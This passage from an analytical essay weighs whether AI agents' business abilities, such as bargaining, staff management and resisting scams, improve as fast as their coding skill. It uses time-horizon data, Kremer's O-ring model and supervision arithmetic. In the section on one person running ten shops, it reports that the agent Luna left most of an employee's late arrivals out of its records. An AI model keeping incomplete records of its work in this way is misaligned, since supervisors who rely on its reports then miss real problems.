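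The remaining argument for equal rates is that METR's messier software tasks improved about as fast as its cleaner ones, though negotiating an invoice is messier than anything in that experiment. The improvement was equal in percentage points, which isn't quite the same as an equal doubling time. With a logistic slope of 0.6 per doubling of the horizon, raising a success rate from 10% to 50% takes 3.7 doublings, while raising it from 30% to 70% takes 2.8.

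### Training favours work that is quick to check

AI companies improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Newsroom America reports that this method has driven the gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. A program can check a bug fix quickly, but a manager who wants to know whether a warning has made an assistant punctual has to wait several weeks, and even then any improvement may have another cause.

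This argument applies more strongly to some of the five demands than to others. A program can score a simulated price negotiation by comparing the final price with both sides' reservation prices, so companies could train models on millions of these negotiations. They can also train models on simulated scams, and one small model trained this way fell for less than half as many as before. These abilities may therefore stay fairly close to the software trend, at least against opponents who resemble the simulated ones. Slower doubling is more plausible for managing staff and finding customers, because the results take longer to appear and are more ambiguous.

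The judgement tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues fit this pattern, since models designed no useful evaluations and judged philosophical arguments poorly.

These results are evidence that the abilities are weak, but they show little about how fast they are improving. A model's evaluation designs could go from hopeless to mediocre over several generations while the number that METR found useful stayed at zero. METR's September assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 used a dataset of rated conceptual arguments, which may be more informative over time because a model can be slightly better or worse at scoring them. Running that dataset on successive models would give a trend.

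### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that no model reliably met the standard Epoch sets for its own work. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. The strongest models did best at coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A month later, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the standard.

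A score of 65% doesn't mean a model could replace 65% of an employee. If a research report has tidy charts but draws the wrong conclusion from them, somebody has to redo the most important part. In the test, models given roughly the context a new employee would have still had trouble with judgement, so missing context can't be the whole explanation.

It offers less evidence about how quickly these abilities are improving. In an earlier attempt, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. AI later met two-thirds of a marking scheme, which looks like rapid progress, but Ho's test covered one person's job and the later one covered work from across the organisation. The two later rounds were also only a month apart, which is too short to reveal a trend.

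### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies also measure how well agents do on their own staff's work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, about where its coding agents remain uneven.

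AI agents' success rates vary widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. They completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses 80% horizons to compare OpenAI's figures, and similar ones from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with METR's trend. For the same models, he finds that the expected horizon on METR's tasks is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, OpenAI's internal horizon lags METR's trend by about 18 months and Google's by about 19. Both gaps arise in technical work at AI companies.

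Naam also reports a larger gap, comparing the internal horizons with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from a METR measurement, and it looks too high. The best 50% horizon in November was about 40 hours, and 80% horizons were four to six times shorter in the models for which METR first compared the two. That suggests an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is much closer to the smaller gap in Naam's other comparison.

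The lag also depends on how reliable the agent has to be. If OpenAI's agents succeed at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, METR's formula gives a slope of about 0.4 and a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. That is about one-eighteenth of 40 hours, so the lag is 15 months at 50% reliability and 18 to 20 months at 80%. This assumes that both success rates describe the same sort of work. A shop needs a success rate above 80% for routine jobs such as payroll, so its lag could be longer.

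Assuming the same slope of 0.4 and tasks that take people equally long, the success rates of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for writing inference code would put the two horizons about six doublings apart. The coding tasks probably take longer, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, the horizon for one technical job may be tens of times longer than the horizon for another in the same company.

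Naam's most important claim for the three hypotheses is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's trend would predict. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for slower doubling, but it has weaknesses. Four months is only slightly longer than one doubling of the software horizon, and the forecasts are extrapolations. OpenAI also wrote in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If a three-hour task in October was harder than a three-hour task in June, the internal horizon would rise slowly even while the agents improved quickly.

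Naam also responds to the objection that some internal jobs may be impossible for any agent because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. To succeed at 80% of all tasks when 15% are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others. With a slope of 0.6, this makes the measured 80% horizon about a fifth as long. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent could reach 80% at a given length only by never failing at the rest. Business work includes hopeless tasks too, such as getting a refund from a bankrupt supplier, so a fair measure would compare agents with people who attempt the same mix.

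None of this evidence measures the business demands directly. Epoch's tasks had no landlord or supplier whose interests conflicted with the agent's, METR's judgement tasks involved no customers, and the company figures come from AI research. But the evidence does show that an agent can have a long time horizon on clean, scored tasks and a much shorter one on real work, even when nobody is trying to cheat it.

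### Why equal multiples aren't equally hard

The offset arithmetic treats every doubling as the same amount of progress. But in October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen found in METR's data that among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI.

If one ability has a 2-minute horizon and another has a 30-minute horizon, the ratio between them is 15, or 3.9 doublings, which the formula converts into a lag of 14 months. But if the flat stretch applied to both, the two abilities would be almost equally strong.

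The stretch also affects the 64-fold example. One sixty-fourth of 40 hours is 37.5 minutes, just above the flat part, and one hundredth is 24 minutes, inside it. In the flat part, a small gain in ability can multiply the horizon several times. If an agent improved steadily at bargaining, its horizon would therefore appear to rise quickly from 2 minutes to 30 and then more slowly. Someone who measured only the early part would conclude that bargaining was catching up with software, while measuring only the later part might lead them to think it was falling behind.

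Nguyen and Fithian studied only software tasks, so bargaining may have a flat stretch elsewhere on the scale, or none. They also see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate beyond about 30 hours, the length of the longest of METR's older tasks. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler calculated a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which could move a 22-month lag by about four months in either direction.

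Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and their reanalysis doesn't use the models' release dates to estimate horizons. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting task difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than the horizons from their own improved method did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general software ability than of the length of task an agent can do.

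Researchers could avoid the flat stretch by calculating similar ability scores for bargaining or managing staff. But one point of bargaining ability would have no fixed relation to one point of software ability. Hours of human work make the two comparable, so without them researchers could not estimate the offset.

Some kinds of work may not have a meaningful time horizon. Fithian notes that in an earlier METR study, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Kwa mentions a related puzzle in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of paid freelance coding jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes, yet it didn't predict whether a model would succeed, so even some software work may lack a meaningful horizon. For robots, Nguyen and Fithian suggest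 that human time may not be the best measure of a task, which is another reason for caution about the two-minute estimate for making coffee.

### Measurements that could separate the hypotheses

To separate the hypotheses, testers would need to time people on tasks that involve each demand, then run several generations of models on the same tasks. For bargaining, they could write a hundred cases that take experienced buyers between five minutes and a week, with known reservation prices and a clear standard for success, and run each new model on them.

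The results would first show whether agents succeed less often in longer negotiations. If they did about as well in week-long negotiations as in five-minute ones, bargaining would have no horizon and there would be no doubling time to calculate. If success fell with length, testers could compare the doubling time of the bargaining horizon with that of the software horizon over the same period. A steady ratio of the software horizon to the bargaining horizon would support a constant offset, and a growing ratio would support slower doubling for bargaining, once the testers had checked for flat stretches.

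Existing business tests can't show whether these abilities improve at the same rate as software skill. Vending-Bench has results for many models, but it scores them by bank balance, and nobody has timed people on it. StoreBench timed people, but its shifts are too similar in length to show whether longer ones are harder.

Measuring the rate of improvement would also take a long time. Suppose each measured horizon is typically off by a factor of two, and testers want to know whether the bargaining horizon doubles every 7.2 months or every 3.6 months, as the software horizon does. With five measurements evenly spaced over 14 months, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about a third of the time. With seven measurements over 22 months, it would detect the difference about three-quarters of the time. A consistent error in the human completion times matters less here, because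 it shifts every horizon by about the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time.

Testers could avoid much of the wait by running older models on the new cases, as METR did when it first plotted its trend from 2019 onward. They would need to keep the cases private, because newer models might otherwise have read about them, as Fable 5.2 had read about Vending-Bench.

The people and models on the other side of each deal would also have to stay the same. Otherwise, improvements on the two sides could cancel out. Measuring resistance to manipulation needs a second series of tests, with new scams from the best attackers available at each date, because an owner's losses depend on the agent's skill relative to the attackers' skill.

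The ability to manage staff would take the most time and effort to measure. A task in which an assistant becomes unreliable over three months takes a human manager three months to complete, even if it needs only ten hours of work. Simulated staff would shorten the task, but testers would still have to check them against real employees. A real employee who quit over one manager's decision can't repeat the same three months with another manager.

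## How far one weak ability holds back a whole business

A weak ability limits the whole business, however strong the other abilities are, only if the business needs that ability and can't get it from somebody else. For example, an agent that bargains badly does little harm to a shop that buys everything at list price. The usual argument for expecting such bottlenecks comes from economics and is decades older than AI agents.

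### Tasks that multiply each other's value

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one type of seal, the O-ring, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around such failures. Each task has a quality $q$, the share of the product's full value that survives when a particular worker does the task. A cook with a $q$ of 0.95 might ruin one meal in 20 or make every meal 5% worse. Leaving out capital, the model multiplies the qualities together:

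$$\text{value} = \text{full value} \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

To conclude from this that one weak ability will hold back a whole business, five things have to be true:

1. The business needs several tasks and can't leave any of them out.
2. Doing one task badly lowers the value of all the others.
3. More work can't make up for worse work. Kremer's examples include chefs and quarterbacks, since two mediocre ones don't add up to a good one.
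4. The business can't buy the weak task from someone who does it better.
5. The business can't switch to a product that needs less of it.

Kremer assumes the first three, and also considers firms that get round a bottleneck through trade or by making something simpler.

Suppose a business depends on office work and the five demands, and its agent scores 0.95 for quality on everything except managing staff, where it scores 0.5. The business then earns 39% of what it could. Perfecting the five strong abilities would raise that only to 50%, while bringing staff management up to 0.95 would raise it to 74%. The formula gives all tasks equal weight, so improving any quality by 5% raises the result by 5%. Staff management is the bottleneck because the other abilities have almost no room to improve.

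A weak ability also reduces the gain from improving the strong ones. In Kremer's example, halving the quality of both machine maintenance and accounting cuts output, and the return on better work in every other task, by 75%. The owner of a badly staffed shop therefore has less reason to pay for an agent that bargains better.

Real shops only partly fit these premises. If nobody unlocks the door in the morning, good prices and full shelves earn nothing. But the café in Stockholm could still sell coffee on the days it ran out of sandwiches. When the worker is an agent, quantity can also sometimes replace quality, because an owner can cheaply run ten copies and keep the best result. This works well for a program she can test, but less well for an email to an angry supplier, because she can send only one draft and can't tell which would win him over.

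### Handing tasks over

If the six abilities added up, each contributing a sixth of the value, the same agent would achieve 88% of that value instead of 39%, and no single weakness could reduce the total by more than a sixth. Few businesses work this way, but an owner gets some of the same protection if she can give the task the agent does badly to a person.

How well this works depends on how much the person needs to know about the rest of the work. Epoch AI observed in 2025 that models could write good emails, but people still wrote their own. Answering an email about a job requires knowing whether the recipient wants the job and when she is free. Splitting work into short pieces doesn't remove this difficulty, because each piece still depends on knowledge from the others.

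How much time AI saves also depends on the order of the steps. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) study production as a sequence of steps, where AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a "chain". Suppose a job has eight steps that take a person ten minutes each, an AI agent can do four of them, and a person spends six minutes checking the work each time the agent hands it back. If the agent's four steps come in a row, the job takes 46 minutes of human time instead of 80, but if they alternate with human steps, it takes 64, because the person has to check the work four times instead of once.

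Giving the agent a step that a person does better can therefore save time. If a human step lies between two of the agent's steps, handing it over saves the ten minutes of work and one six-minute check. This is worthwhile unless the agent's extra mistakes take up more than 16 minutes of someone's time. Demirer and colleagues find that existing AI use fits this logic, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps next to it.

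### One person and ten shops

Suppose a shop owner works 60 hours a week, and an agent takes over 90% of those hours. A person has to do the remaining six. Someone who works 60 hours a week can then run at most ten such shops, and in general, if the agent does a share $a$ of the hours, the limit is

$$\text{shops per person} = \frac{1}{1-a}$$

If an agent did 95% of the work, one owner could run at most 20 shops, and at 99% the limit would be 100. If the number of shops stayed the same, an agent that did 90% of the work would leave jobs for only one owner in ten. That would be a very large economic change, even though every shop would still have a human supervisor.

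Most of the savings also come before the agent is fully autonomous. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, the 60 hours a week it takes to run a shop are worth $1,800. A supervised agent saves $1,620 of that, not counting the cost of running the agent. Eliminating the supervision would save only another $180.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that when AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which could grow to fill the day. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that the job might shrink, so that fewer people do it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, describe how the remaining work could become more valuable. When a machine takes over some tasks, a worker can give more attention to the rest, and if the value of the job depends on the quality of each task multiplied together, doing those better raises the value of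 the whole job.

An owner who keeps only one shop could then spend 60 hours a week on work that used to get six. The extra time might help a lawyer preparing a difficult case, but in a shop with two assistants and a few suppliers it would soon stop helping, so one person running several shops looks more likely.

Ten shops is also an upper limit, because it assumes that the supervisor knows which six hours of work need her. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' boutique, left most of an employee's late arrivals out of its records, so a supervisor who relied on those records would have seen only part of the problem. If she also has to review everything the agent does, and reviewing takes a tenth as long as doing the work herself, each shop takes 11.4 hours of her week and she can run only five.

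### When the human work can't wait

A burst pipe needs immediate attention, while a lease negotiation can be scheduled. Suppose the agent does everything except deal with emergencies. Each shop has one emergency a week, at a random time during its 60 opening hours, and a person needs an hour to resolve it. Counting only the hours of work, one person could look after 60 shops.

Emergencies overlap, which limits how many shops she can cover. If she covers $n$ shops and can't leave one emergency for another, the share that happens while she is busy is $n/(n+60)$. That is half of them with 60 shops and one in seven with ten. To answer 95% of calls immediately, she can cover only three shops. She would then spend about three hours a week on emergencies and the rest of the time waiting for them.

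Sharing the work helps a great deal. If four people jointly covered 60 shops, or 15 per person, at least one would be available for more than 98% of emergencies. But each of them must be able to reach any shop quickly, so this suits a chain in one city better than shops scattered across a country. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) reach the related conclusion that the productivity of a whole economy is particularly sensitive to tasks with too few workers.

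Most negotiations can wait a day, but when an assistant doesn't turn up or a driver can't get in, someone usually has to respond within minutes. Owners can therefore handle bargaining for many shops more easily than staffing or repairs.

### Paying people to do the work

Bottlenecks often do less harm than predicted because firms find substitutes. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links* makes this point about national economies, although it finds that weak links still greatly magnify the differences between rich and poor countries.

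The most obvious way for an agent to get physical work done is to hire people. Employees can carry, count and repair things, and handle conversations that go better face to face. But the agent then has to manage them and risk some dishonesty, as when Luna's employee bought snacks on the company card. Luna's boutique and the Stockholm café show that this arrangement can keep a shop open, with Andon Labs as the legal employer in the boutique, but not yet that it can make one profitable.

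An owner could also outsource management to an agency that supplies and supervises staff. If the agency adds $5 an hour to wages, this costs $300 over a 60-hour week. That is more than the $180 for six hours of a human supervisor's time, and the agency is one more supplier to bargain with.

Buying from outside also requires a reliable supplier. Kremer describes how McDonald's arranged its own beef production in Russia because it couldn't buy good enough beef there and wasn't allowed to import it. Taking work in-house avoids a bad supplier but adds tasks that can go wrong. An agent that can't find a dependable delivery firm could hire a driver instead, but would then have to manage the driver.

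### Choosing a simpler business

Kremer also lets firms choose how many tasks their product involves. An extra task is worth adding only if it adds more value than the extra risk of mistakes takes away. It has to raise the value produced per task by more than 5.3% for a worker who keeps 95% of the value on each task, and by more than 25% for one who keeps 80%. An agent that is bad at managing fresh food may therefore earn more from a café that sells only coffee, since it gives up the revenue from sandwiches but avoids losses from spoiled tomatoes.

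This fits what Andon Labs has seen. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that AI performs better in simpler operations, and that vending machines remain among its best businesses. After a year of running one, he doubted humans could do much better. He has an interest in saying so, and people still have to refill the machine.

An online business that sells documents or advice has no stock, premises or shop assistants to manage, but it has to find customers without any passers-by. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the best evidence so far, all fifteen online businesses lost money, though they had only 77 hours.

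Simple businesses also attract competition. If an agent can open a profitable web shop with $1,000 and an afternoon's work, thousands of other agents can copy it. Prices will then fall until only shops with something hard to copy, such as a good location or loyal customers, still make money. Getting those may require the abilities that the owner was trying to do without.

### Letting agents trade under fixed rules

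A marketplace could replace haggling with a rule. For example, the buyer's and seller's agents could each submit a secret limit and trade at the midpoint if the limits overlap. If the drinks kiosk's agent entered its true limit of 91 cents a can and the wholesaler's agent entered 84, the kiosk would pay 87.5 cents. Flattery, threats and forged letters would not affect the price because the system would accept only numbers.

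But each side can gain by misstating its limit. If the kiosk's agent enters 86 cents and the wholesaler's enters 88, they make no deal, although any price between 84 and 91 would have suited both. Choosing which number to enter is still bargaining, done in a single move. Somebody also still has to check whether the cans arrived dented. And both businesses now have to deal with the company that runs the marketplace, which is powerful because it sets the fees and can change the rules.

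The agents in Anthropic's Project Deal haggled freely, and the stronger model got better prices. This is evidence that agents can trade with each other, but it doesn't show that fixed rules would protect a weak bargainer. Large retailers already reorder stock automatically under standing contracts, which is closer to trading by fixed rules, but people usually negotiate those contracts first.

### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

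How far weak abilities hold back a shop is a small version of a dispute about the whole economy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They think the next step is to ask how testing could be faster, instead of treating such limits as permanent. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will transform society by removing such obstacles.

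Software companies offer some support for this view. In a note on AI's growing share of research work at Anthropic, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep doing the essential work that falls between tasks, because it is too hard to specify for them to hand it over.

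Some economists reach similar conclusions from the weak-link argument. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I*, implies that output will be only 4% higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). But the result depends heavily on how soon automation arrives. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, which would double the economy in under six years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

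The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the strongest opposing argument of 2026, and its strength comes largely from accepting that AI's abilities are uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel grants that AI is currently worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous maths problems but can't replace a video editor. But AI research has many measurable goals, so it is the sort of work AI is good at. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

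The argument depends on progress in one area carrying over to others. Patel points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also proved good at generating images. Better learning methods could likewise improve bargaining and staff management without anyone working on either skill separately.

Market incentives support the same conclusion. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas evenly over all tasks, whereas companies have most to gain from improving the bottlenecks. In the six-ability example, fixing staff management adds 35 percentage points and perfecting everything else adds 11, so an AI company that wanted to sell to shops would have reason to work on staff management first. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026)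 suggests paying people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, then training AI on the recordings.

Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading agents. Recordings may not close that gap for managing people, because a recording of a manager giving a harsh warning shows how the employee reacted but not whether a gentler warning would have worked better.

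More ability also wouldn't remove every limit. A more capable agent still has to wait for customers to respond to a new price and can't legally employ a shop assistant. The writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* that when she raised the problem of medical regulation at a dinner, an employee of an AI lab replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive". A persuasive agent might get a permit sooner, but a regulator that requires trial results would still have to wait for them, and a shop would face landlords and fraudsters whose agents were just as persuasive.

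The optimists' better answer to the slowness of organisations is that AI can transform an industry without existing companies changing. Petersson thinks the danger to those companies comes from new ones with almost no people. This is a serious argument in small retail, where a new kiosk has no committees or old systems to slow it down. But his timetable for replacing people runs from zero years for a vending machine company to perhaps two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. Lichtenberg attributes the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability, not intelligence. Petersson's view of the limits that better models can't remove is closer to that of Kapoor and colleagues than his talk of companies without people suggests.

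If Patel is right, weaknesses such as losing a staff handbook or giving in to a forged letter could disappear within a few years. The kiosk would then probably need very little human help, but a pharmacy might still need a licensed person on the premises.

Well-informed people disagree widely about when this might happen. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a better than even chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Even on Erdil's estimate, an owner who signs a five-year lease today has about a one-in-five chance of seeing such AI before the lease is half over. It may be worth paying a little extra for a short contract with whoever supplies the abilities her agent lacks.
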